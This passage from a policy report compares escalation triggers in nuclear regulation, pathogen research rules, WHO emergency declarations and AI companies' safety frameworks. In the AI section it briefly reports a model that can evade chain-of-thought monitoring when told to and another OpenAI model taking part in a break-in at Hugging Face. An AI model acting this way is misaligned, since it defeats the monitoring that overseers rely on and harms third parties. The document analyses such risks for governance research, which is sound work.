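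Why the NRC held back is still contested. The trade magazine ENR reported that the agency's inspector general found staff had allowed a delay of about six weeks, largely out of concern about the cost to FirstEnergy. The commissioners replied through their chairman, Meserve (2003), in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel*, accepting part of one of the inspector general's five findings and calling the others "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". The agency also complained that a draft of the GAO report lacked balance.

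In the commissioners' defence, the draft order concerned cracks, and nobody at the NRC knew about the cavity. The six-week delay also made little difference to corrosion that had gone on for years. But the staff couldn't have known that when they agreed to wait. They had evidence they considered strong enough for an order, and once the company objected, the date became negotiable. No rule set a deadline for the NRC to sign the order or publish its reasons for not signing.

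An earlier chance to catch the problem had also passed. During refuelling in 2000, someone showed the NRC's resident inspector an image, reproduced by GAO, of rust and boric acid on the reactor lid. The plant went back into operation. Having an inspector on site gave the regulator access to the warning sign, but someone still had to recognise what it meant and pass it on.

### IAEA safeguards and the Iran file

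IAEA safeguards start from the "significant quantity", which the agency's safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, but the IAEA figure allows for losses during manufacture. Critics have long argued that a skilled designer would need less.

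The agency combines these amounts with timeliness goals, which set how soon inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. The goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, three months for the same material in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment first. The periods are based roughly on how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts. Inspectors therefore look more often where there is less time between the warning sign and the harm, which puts premise 3 of the argument for triggers into practice.

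Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors who detect non-compliance report it to the director general, who passes the report to the agency's board of 35 governments. If the board finds non-compliance, it calls on the state to comply and reports the case to the UN Security Council. No amount of missing material triggers a referral automatically, and the statute sets no deadline for the board to decide.

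Iran's case shows how much discretion the board has. In November 2003 the director general reported that Iran had concealed enrichment and other nuclear work for many years, in breach of its safeguards agreement. The board deplored this but didn't make a formal finding of non-compliance, because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating a suspension of enrichment. It made the finding in September 2005, by 22 votes to 1 with 12 abstentions, and referred Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council imposed its first sanctions that December, three years after the director general's report.

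The safeguards system was designed to detect some diversions within a month, but it took more than two years to refer Iran's case, even though its own inspectors had established the main facts. There was a real argument for waiting, since Iran suspended enrichment for part of that time and an early referral might have ended the talks.

By May 2025, Iran held about 409 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, containing roughly 245 kilograms of uranium-235, or nearly ten significant quantities. The stock was under IAEA monitoring, and its size alone didn't amount to non-compliance. On June 12 the IAEA board again found Iran in breach, this time over undeclared material and activities that Iran had failed to explain. Israel attacked Iran the next day, before any new referral. Israel had been preparing for longer than a day, so the vote didn't cause the attack, but a formal finding can't ensure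 that governments will respond through the safeguards process.

### What carries over to AI

Engineers can calculate what a drywell reading of 240 rem per hour means because they know how much radioactivity the coolant carries and how the detector responds. The colours in the action matrix are based partly on decades of records of how often pumps and valves fail. Nobody can convert a model's score on a cyberattack test into a yearly chance of catastrophe in the same way. A threshold for AI will therefore be a judgement about where concern should start, and developers will have more room to dispute it than a power company has to dispute a radiation reading.

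Reactors also stay in place, and inspectors can count fuel rods and detect when plutonium is missing from a store. Copying a model's weights leaves the original intact, so an inventory would not reveal the copy. Checks on AI agreements therefore need other methods, which the section on response levels covers. AI also changes faster than nuclear plants do. The operator of a plant that stays in Column 3 for three years may be invited to meet the commissioners, and by then an AI model would be several generations old.

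One reply is that the most useful features of the nuclear systems are procedures that don't depend on physics, and that applying them to AI wouldn't require a theory of how the model works. A legislature could require AI developers to declare one of several published levels within a fixed time of seeing a test result. It could let a disputed result stand during an appeal and require a senior official to sign any departure from the rules. It could also station government inspectors inside the companies, where they would see failed tests and internal incidents before the companies formally reported them.

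This reply is largely right, but procedure can't fully replace a clear reading. A 15-minute limit works because operators seldom have to debate whether the monitor has passed 240. If AI testers disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, they will also argue about when the clock started. Drafters could start the clock at a more clear-cut event, such as the delivery of a test report, and require only more tests when a result is doubtful. Inspectors would also need enough expertise to understand what they see, as Davis-Besse showed.

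The action matrix suggests another way to regulate AI without an equivalent of reactor physics. Many of its inputs concern how well the operator does its job, and the examples for Column 5 are mostly about lost confidence in the company. A regulator could judge an AI developer on similar grounds, such as whether it ran the tests it promised, reported incidents on time and fixed the security holes that inspectors found. These facts are much easier to establish than how dangerous a model is. But a careful company can still build a dangerous model, so these checks could supplement capability tests but not replace them.

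Better science alone wouldn't stop officials and governments from delaying the most serious step. The NRC understood reactors and the IAEA had strong evidence of Iran's concealment, yet both left that step to the discretion of officials or governments, who put it off when it would have had unwelcome consequences. An AI regulator would have weaker evidence and probably face similar pressure from companies and allies. It would need a deadline for signing an order or publishing its reasons for refusing more than the NRC did in 2001, though a deadline could also push officials into restricting a model because of a result they don't yet understand.

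## Biosafety levels, research pauses and health emergency declarations

Nuclear regulators mostly escalate after something has started to go wrong, whereas laboratories must have protective measures in place before a dangerous microbe arrives. The more dangerous the microbe, the more measures they need. AI companies borrowed this principle, most directly Anthropic, which modelled its AI Safety Levels on laboratory biosafety levels. Triggers have been harder to design in other parts of biology and public health. The US government has spent more than a decade trying to define which pathogen experiments are too dangerous to fund, and the World Health Organization (WHO) has taken weeks or months to declare an emergency after learning of an outbreak.

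### Risk groups and containment levels

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) divides microbes into four risk groups, based on how serious a disease they cause in people and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Biosafety levels, also called containment levels, describe a laboratory's building, equipment and working practices.

| Risk group | Example | Usual level | Some of what the laboratory needs |
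|---|---|---|---|
| 1: doesn't make healthy adults ill | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | 1 | A sink for washing hands; staff can work on an open bench |
| 2: disease is rarely serious, and treatment or prevention often exists | *Salmonella* | 2 | Restricted access; ventilated cabinets for work that could cause splashes or a fine spray |
| 3: serious or lethal disease; treatment or prevention may exist | Tuberculosis bacteria | 3 | Two sets of self-closing doors; air that flows inward; cabinets for all open work with the microbe |
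| 4: serious or lethal disease, usually without treatment or prevention | Ebola virus | 4 | Air-supplied suits or sealed cabinets; filtered exhaust air |

The risk group alone doesn't determine the biosafety level, because the danger also depends on the procedure and the skill of the staff. During the COVID-19 pandemic, American guidance allowed laboratories to test patient samples at level 2 but called for level 3 to grow the virus. Because many people assumed that the risk group and biosafety level always have the same number, WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition* starts from an assessment of the actual work. It also moves away from numbered levels. *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual*, from ABSA, an association of biosafety professionals, explains that the manual now covers levels 2 and 3 under "heightened control measures" and level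 4 under "maximum containment measures".

The duty to report accidents also gets stricter at higher levels. Under current American rules, summarized in NIH (2026), an institution must immediately report a clear exposure at level 2, and a possible exposure as well at levels 3 and 4. A proposal open for comment until October 19 would extend the duty to any incident at levels 3 and 4. An AI regulator could similarly require developers of the most capable models to also report smaller incidents that other developers need not report.

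Biosafety levels work because microbiologists usually know the hazard beforehand. Tuberculosis, for example, has made people ill for thousands of years. An AI developer learns what a new model can do only by training and testing it, so it must choose the security for a training run based on a forecast. Biologists who alter a pathogen have a similar problem, because nobody has studied the microbe they are about to make. The US government has tried to deal with these experiments separately.

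### The 2014 pause and the review policy of 2017

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Critics feared that the virus could escape or that terrorists could copy the method. Such work became known as gain-of-function research because it gives a pathogen new abilities. The government first responded with a list of 15 pathogens and seven kinds of experiment that needed special attention. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials checked a few hundred projects on those pathogens and found that only a handful met the criteria. The list was easy to apply, but it couldn't include a pathogen that nobody had thought of.

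On October 17, 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the White House stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants to pause such work voluntarily. Nature reported that Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had led one of the ferret studies, planned to comply once he understood which of his projects the directive affected.

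The definition proved too broad in places. The pause initially stopped 21 projects, and NIH later exempted 10 of them, including five on MERS. Researchers had argued that they needed to adapt the MERS virus to mice to test treatments.

The exit rule was also weak. The White House would wait for advice from two expert bodies before deciding whether and how to lift the pause, and it expected them to finish within about a year. NIH lifted the pause on December 19, 2017, more than three years after it began. Some of that time was spent on a serious study of the risks, but the government had no deadline for renewing the pause or explaining why it was continuing.

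The review policy that replaced it covered any pathogen, but only if the altered version would probably be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. The funding agency decided which proposals to refer to a committee at the Department of Health and Human Services on that basis, and the committee received only a handful in its first years. Officials who wanted to support a project therefore also decided whether anyone outside the agency would examine it.

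One NIH grant from this period had a numerical trigger. Through the American nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, it funded experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that combined parts of bat coronaviruses. NIH staff decided that neither the pause nor, later, the review policy applied, because they didn't expect the combined viruses to be more dangerous to people. As a precaution, they required the researchers to stop and notify the agency if a combined virus grew more than ten times as well as the original.

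In 2021 NIH said that one of the viruses had made mice sicker and that EcoHealth had broken the grant's requirement to report this promptly. EcoHealth replied that it had described the experiment in a routine report in 2018, and disputed that its measurements showed the kind of growth the condition covered. The viruses were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic. But the dispute shows that the condition needed to specify the measurement as well as an exact number, and that someone other than the grant holder should have checked it.

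COVID-19 made the 2017 definition look too narrow. It kills a small share of the people it infects, so a strict reading of "highly virulent" could have excluded a virus like it, but it caused enormous harm because it spreads so easily. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported in the New York Times that the government's biosecurity advisers proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate.

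### The 2024 policy and the order that replaced it

In May 2024, the Biden administration published a new policy lowering the standard for special review to pathogens that could spread widely and would probably cause moderate to severe disease. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) reported that more studies would need this review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal that had worried many scientists. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long called for tighter rules, gave the policy an A minus, according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). He found it clearer than the old guidance but was disappointed that the public wouldn't receive detailed information about risky projects.

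The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement within 120 days and suspended funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced two days later that the order superseded the agency's use of the 2024 policy, so a definition that experts had worked on for years was never tested in practice.

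NIH then had to decide which existing projects the order covered. By July 2025 it had suspended more than 40 awards, at least 22 of them for tuberculosis research, according to Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for such research. Many of these projects used common techniques to identify genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics. The group objected that such work studies existing resistance and doesn't create a more dangerous microbe.

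Staff at NIH's infectious disease institute had left nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies off the list of potential dangerous gain-of-function projects because they considered them safe. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, put them back. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces the agency's explanation that its leaders had requested every project that could *potentially* meet the definition, and that the staff had "inappropriately made an assessment" of which ones did.

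When officials have little time and a mistake could be catastrophic, there is a case for Memoli's approach of pausing everything doubtful and sorting it out later. But they have to do the sorting soon, and the replacement policy came more than ten months late. According to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, 40 projects were still suspended as of September 2026, about half of them related to tuberculosis (*美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议*, 2026).

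The United States Government (2026) published the replacement on July 20. It bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a microbe more transmissible, making it resistant to a useful drug, changing which hosts it infects, and recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that could "potentially" have such an outcome needs a review first.

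The new definition avoids the weakness of a list, but its terms are very broad. A "biological agent" is any microorganism that can harm a living thing or spoil food, which includes bread mould. The condition about societal consequences therefore has to exclude all the harmless work, but it sets no numerical threshold. The closest it comes is the example of a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system. According to a footnote, officials should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, which is hard to apply to a category that is supposed to be banned outright.

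More people now share the decision. The researcher attests in writing whether a proposal might fall under the policy, the institution certifies the application, and a single government-wide body reviews doubtful cases and makes a recommendation to the funding agency. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the cases in which researchers answered no. This is an improvement on 2017, when the agency that wanted to fund a project could keep it from review.

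The review body is due by October 18 and guidance for institutions by mid-November. The 2025 suspensions continue until both are in place. Scientists can't yet tell how officials will use the policy. Lipsitch, quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, thinks it could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argues that the broad categories will hinder the response to future outbreaks. The ban doesn't cover privately funded research, because Congress would have to pass a law to include it. It also doesn't cover purely computational work in the United States, including the design of new pathogens on a computer.

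AI legislators face a similar choice. A threshold for computing power has much the same strength and weakness as the list of 15 pathogens. A rule about what a model could help people do, like the seven outcomes, covers unfamiliar dangers but leaves officials a lot to interpret. Legislators can also combine the two approaches, as countries do to decide when to report an outbreak to WHO.

### Annex 2: when a country must report an outbreak

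The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, bind nearly every country. Annex 2 contains a flowchart, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, which health officials follow when they detect something unusual.

1. They check whether the event is a case of smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. If it is, they notify WHO, even if there is only one case.
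2. If it isn't, they check whether it needs further assessment. Outbreaks of certain known diseases, such as cholera, yellow fever and Ebola, always do. So does any other event that might concern other countries, even if nobody knows the cause.
3. For these events they answer four questions. Is the impact on public health serious? Is the event unusual or unexpected? Is there a significant risk of international spread? Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?
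4. If at least two answers are yes, they notify WHO. If not, they keep watching and reassess when they learn more.

WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* gives countries 24 hours after the assessment to notify WHO. Suppose a hospital in a port city sees a dozen pneumonia cases that no test can explain. Officials may not know for weeks how deadly the disease is, so they can't answer the question about impact. But the cases are unusual, and ships could carry the infection abroad, so the country has to notify WHO. The questions still require judgement, but uncertainty about one of them needn't delay the report.

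The threshold for notification can be this low because notifying doesn't commit WHO or other countries to any particular measure. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea of an "always notify" list to AI incidents such as the theft of model weights.

### From notification to declaration

The next step up is for WHO's director-general to declare a "public health emergency of international concern". The term means an extraordinary event that puts other countries at risk through international spread and may need a coordinated response. The director-general first asks a committee of outside experts for advice but doesn't have to follow it. In July 2022, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus declared an emergency over mpox although nine committee members opposed it and only six supported it.

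No count of cases or deaths triggers a WHO emergency declaration, and the time from notification to declaration varies widely. WHO published Guinea's notification of Ebola on March 23, 2014, and declared an emergency 138 days later, on August 8. By then officials had counted about 1,700 cases and more than 900 deaths in four countries. Internal documents the Associated Press later obtained showed that senior WHO staff had discussed a declaration in June but worried about angering the affected countries and damaging their economies.

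The delay for COVID-19 was much shorter, at 30 days. On December 31, 2019, WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authority about unexplained pneumonia. WHO asked for details the next day and received them on January 3. The committee met on January 22 and 23 but couldn't agree, and Tedros declared an emergency on January 30. Even the nearly automatic step needed some prompting, since WHO learned of the outbreak from a website rather than a formal notification.

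The committee gave a reason for the last week of delay in its statement of January 23. Several members thought it was too early to declare an emergency, partly because of the "binary nature" of the decision, and the committee suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. Without one, experts who were fairly worried but not certain had to overstate their concern or wait. WHO had also been criticised for exaggerating the 2009 flu pandemic, when it declared an emergency within days of the first reports.

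A faster declaration might not have changed much, because a declaration doesn't restrict anyone. The director-general can only issue recommendations, which governments may ignore. Many countries did little in February 2020 even though the emergency was already in force, and an independent panel that reviewed the response called February a lost month. Unlike the American research pauses, the recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them.

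Governments agreed on amendments to the regulations in June 2024, and most of them have been bound since September 2025. The United States rejected them. The amendments, which appear in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), add a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one if an infectious disease already qualifies as an international emergency and meets four further conditions:

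- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It exceeds what their health systems can handle, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid, equitable and stronger international action that involves whole governments and societies.

The words "high risk" allow the director-general to act before hospitals are full. But the new level is above the existing emergency, while the committee in January 2020 had suggested one below it. Negotiators discussed an earlier, lower alert but left it out, so an expert who thinks an outbreak is worrying but not yet an emergency still has no formal level to recommend.

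### The cost of reporting

On November 24, 2021, scientists in South Africa reported a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. Britain announced a ban on flights from the region the next day, and the European Union and the United States soon followed. Dutch scientists later found the variant in samples collected in the Netherlands before the bans. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that other countries were punishing South Africa for its skill in detecting variants.

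The regulations are meant to discourage such bans. A country that goes beyond WHO's recommendations and significantly interferes with travel must send WHO its reasons within 48 hours, and WHO can ask it to reconsider. Countries face no penalty for refusing, and dozens imposed bans or other restrictions during the Ebola epidemic of 2014. The fear of restrictions also affects declarations. When Ebola broke out in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, the committee advised three times against declaring an emergency. At the third meeting, in June 2019, it was concerned that a declaration could lead to travel and trade restrictions that would do more harm than good. Tedros declared an emergency the following month, almost a year after the outbreak was announced.

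Such penalties clearly give governments a reason to conceal outbreaks, but the number of reports they prevent is hard to measure because nobody can count the concealed outbreaks. South Africa reported Omicron promptly despite the risk. The fourth question in Annex 2 complicates the decision, since an official who expects trade restrictions has a stronger duty to report just when the incentive to conceal is also stronger. The risk of concealment is one reason the 2005 revision lets WHO use unofficial sources and ask governments to confirm what it finds, as it did with Wuhan.

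An AI developer that reports a dangerous test result may end up like South Africa, with its own model restricted while a competitor that tested less carefully keeps selling. A regulator can reduce this problem by restricting every model of similar capability, and by making the consequences of concealment worse than those of an honest report. The American pathogen policy of July 2026 takes the second approach. A scientist whose experiment unexpectedly produces a banned result must stop and report it within 24 hours, and one who fails to recognise and report it can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. But a scientist who reports the result still loses the experiment, and the policy offers no assurance that the rest of the project will continue.

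## Capability thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies have already set triggers for themselves in safety frameworks, which state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Usually the same company writes the threshold, runs the test, decides whether the model has crossed it and chooses the response. Governments can still learn from companies' experience with these frameworks, because several models have now reached the thresholds and their developers had to act.

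### How the frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains: biology and chemistry, cyberattack, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI adds a domain only if the danger meets five criteria. For example, the capability must be measurable, and the harm must be severe, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The draft law that Anthropic circulated has a far lower threshold for catastrophe, so a model could cause a catastrophe under the draft while doing far less harm than OpenAI's criterion requires.

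Each domain has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model rated High would make an existing danger significantly worse, and OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. A model rated Critical would create an unprecedented danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place while still developing it.

OpenAI begins testing with automated evaluations and chooses in advance a score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, give it the best available tools, and treat the result as a lower bound on what it can do. If the result is unclear, slower investigations can follow, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can reject.

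The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The first, CB-1, is giving people with basic technical training significant help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. The second, CB-2, is help with novel ones. The third concerns AI systems that people rely on so heavily that the systems could carry out serious sabotage, and the fourth is automated research.

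Anthropic no longer names the tests that would show whether a model has crossed a threshold. It says it can't give that much detail in advance, and instead expects developers to make a strong argument that their models are safe. Its first policy, from 2023, was more specific. The tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need about six times as much effective computing power to reach the dangerous capability. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it hadn't designed its tests in one domain to establish that buffer, and it dropped the number because nobody could confidently predict the right one (Anthropic, 2026).

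Where the companies use numbers, they don't agree on them. One way to cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research is for AI progress to run at twice its normal rate, probably because AI is doing much of the research. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, measured in effective computing power, doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, and they would improve 81-fold. OpenAI's Critical threshold for the same danger can require progress five times as fast as in 2024, sustained for several months. Both companies based their numbers on judgements about when to worry, rather than on an estimate of the risk.

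Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one to give warning before a model reaches that level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattack but, in the company's judgement, not the critical level.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in July 2025. It has a similar early warning, called a yellow line, and a red line that marks unacceptable risk. Below the yellow line, developers can release a model as usual and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, they need stronger safeguards and a controlled release. Beyond the red line, they should suspend development, release or both. The assessment also considers where the model will run and who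 might misuse it. When the laboratory tested recent models in 2025, it found none beyond a red line, but most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation.

### Cyberattack compared

Cyberattack shows best how far the frameworks differ.

| Framework | Threshold | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model removes bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | Protect the weights; add safeguards against misuse before release, and against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
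| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems; or it devises and carries out a new kind of attack when given only a goal | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security that are good enough |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional harm on a severe scale | Protect the weights; review the case for the safeguards before release |
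| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | A yellow line for early warning and a red line for intolerable risk | Controlled release after the yellow line; suspension after the red |
| Anthropic | None | None specific to cyberattack |

OpenAI's thresholds describe what the model can do, while Google DeepMind's describes the extra harm that would follow. Applying Google DeepMind's threshold requires estimating who would use the model and what they could have done without it. OpenAI's wording is easier to turn into a test, but it doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how well defended they must be. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It adds that a model could help human attackers enormously before it automates anything, which the word "automating" might miss.

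Under Anthropic's policy, the ability to break into most of the world's banks wouldn't by itself put a model over a threshold, although it could count as evidence that the model was capable of sabotage. This gap matters more than any difference in wording between the companies' frameworks. Anthropic could still choose to hold such a model back, but if a law required each company to follow its own framework, the same model could face restrictions at OpenAI and none at Anthropic.

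### What happened when models reached a threshold

The first of these cases involved biology. In May 2025 Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to people with basic training, so it activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards the day the model went on sale. These include filters that block dangerous answers, exemptions for vetted users, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and tighter security for the model's weights. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued, reasonably, that attackers were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it, but it was relaxing a standard just before having to meet it.

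Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, describes a closer call on CB-2, the company's threshold for novel weapons. Without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that it hadn't crossed the threshold. The company had revised CB-2 two weeks earlier, saying that the new version better tracked the threat. A model now crosses it if it can replace expertise that perhaps a few hundred specialists in the world have. Crossing it would have required Anthropic to extend its existing protections to more uses and to advise policymakers, but not to stop anything. Because the consequences are mild, the company has less reason to understate what a model can do, but crossing the threshold also adds less protection.

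OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High capability level in biology. The following month it released ChatGPT Agent with that rating and additional safeguards as a precaution, although it had no firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, OpenAI based its warning on rising test scores. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though every new model could reach High. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

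GPT-6 Astra was a harder test because the framework prescribed a halt. OpenAI concluded on the night of August 6, 2026, that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new requirements, while work that did meet them continued.

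The evidence became stronger over the next few weeks. GPT-5.6 had stopped short of a complete attack on a browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the new model, Astra, built one that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Astra also combined several flaws in a well-defended operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. It scored 100% on a public benchmark for exploiting known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers had been in its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI rated the model Critical on September 1 and released it on September 3, 27 days after the first announcement.

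OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for the latest models it intended to release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. It is unclear how much of this interruption was due to the threshold, because the pause was partly a response to a July break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which another OpenAI model had taken part.

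When OpenAI released Astra, it initially let only a small group of testers use the model for advanced cybersecurity, with a programme for defenders to follow. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Further filters backed up these refusals. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's admission that these limits would also prevent some agencies and businesses from repairing their own systems.

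One safeguard had also become less dependable. OpenAI monitors the reasoning a model writes down while it works, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade this monitoring when testers tell it to. OpenAI considers the release acceptable mainly because Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor in ordinary tests.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is debatable. It never stopped all development of Astra. In its defence, the framework required a halt only until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI introduced stricter controls on the day it raised the alarm. But OpenAI had also written in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. On August 18 that update was still only a plan, so outsiders had no previously published standard against which to compare Astra's safeguards. The exit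 rule was very weak, because OpenAI could end the halt by deciding that its own new measures were sufficient.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. This is the clearest case of a company holding back a model, and it didn't result from a capability threshold. By November, OpenAI required a model to pass one safety review before moving from research to employee use and another before public release. Such reviews can catch a model that behaves badly even if it is no more capable than its predecessor.

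### The end of Anthropic's pledge to pause

According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic promised in its first policy to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next safety level. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against novel biological weapons by making its systems secure enough to stop well-resourced attackers, but for its own systems it promises only protections at least as strong as its existing ones.

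Anthropic's main reason is that the total risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies pause and others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet but considers it likely. It also found fixed lists of safeguards too rigid, because it couldn't know years ahead which measures a future model would need.

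On February 10, two weeks before the new policy replaced the rule, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 didn't cross its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Because of this doubt, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models of that strength.

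Critics reply that a promise the company can change at any time isn't a real commitment. Karnofsky partly agrees. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he says Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, particularly if other developers didn't make similar commitments, but readers could easily think the promise was binding. The remaining disagreement is whether a revocable promise is worth having. It probably has some value, because dropping it publicly is embarrassing and employees can hold managers to it while it stands, but it won't stop a company that has a strong commercial reason to continue.

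In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must explain why the benefits of the company's models justify the dangers, and the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy decide whether the explanation is good enough. Outside review is compulsory if a report on a model that has crossed the automated research threshold leaves out information that outsiders need to judge the risk. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also require an outside review, but that review may stay private.

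### Clauses about rivals

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has a model past the automated research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will hold back until it can make a strong case for safety or loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, Anthropic will match those safeguards, delaying if necessary. Neither promise applies in the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one company is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but doesn't commit to one.

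OpenAI's framework contains a narrower exception. If the company rigorously confirms that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own. It must announce the change, judge that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival. The last condition still allows OpenAI to reduce its safeguards to just above the rival's level. If other developers adopted the same rule, one careless release could lower safeguards across the industry. Google DeepMind also said in the February 2025 version of its framework that how far it follows its own rules may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

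These exceptions are understandable in a voluntary policy, but a law that bound all competitors would remove much of the justification for them, at least within one country.

### How outsiders graded the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies on each of 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each score with quotations and reasons, and combines the scores using weights.

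Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most could improve a great deal by copying their competitors. The median company fell furthest short of these combined best practices in governance (who decides and who checks the decision), scoring 20% against 75%. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody had listed yet.

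The percentages are scores for written frameworks, and a company may do more or less than it has written down. Anthropic's score of 34%, which predates the policy it adopted in 2026, doesn't mean that the company controls a third of the risk. The grading also required judgement. Its criteria follow a proposal led by Siméon Campos, one of the study's own authors, and someone with a different idea of good risk management would have produced different scores. The wording of the frameworks is easier to check. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear justification.

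### What governments could adopt

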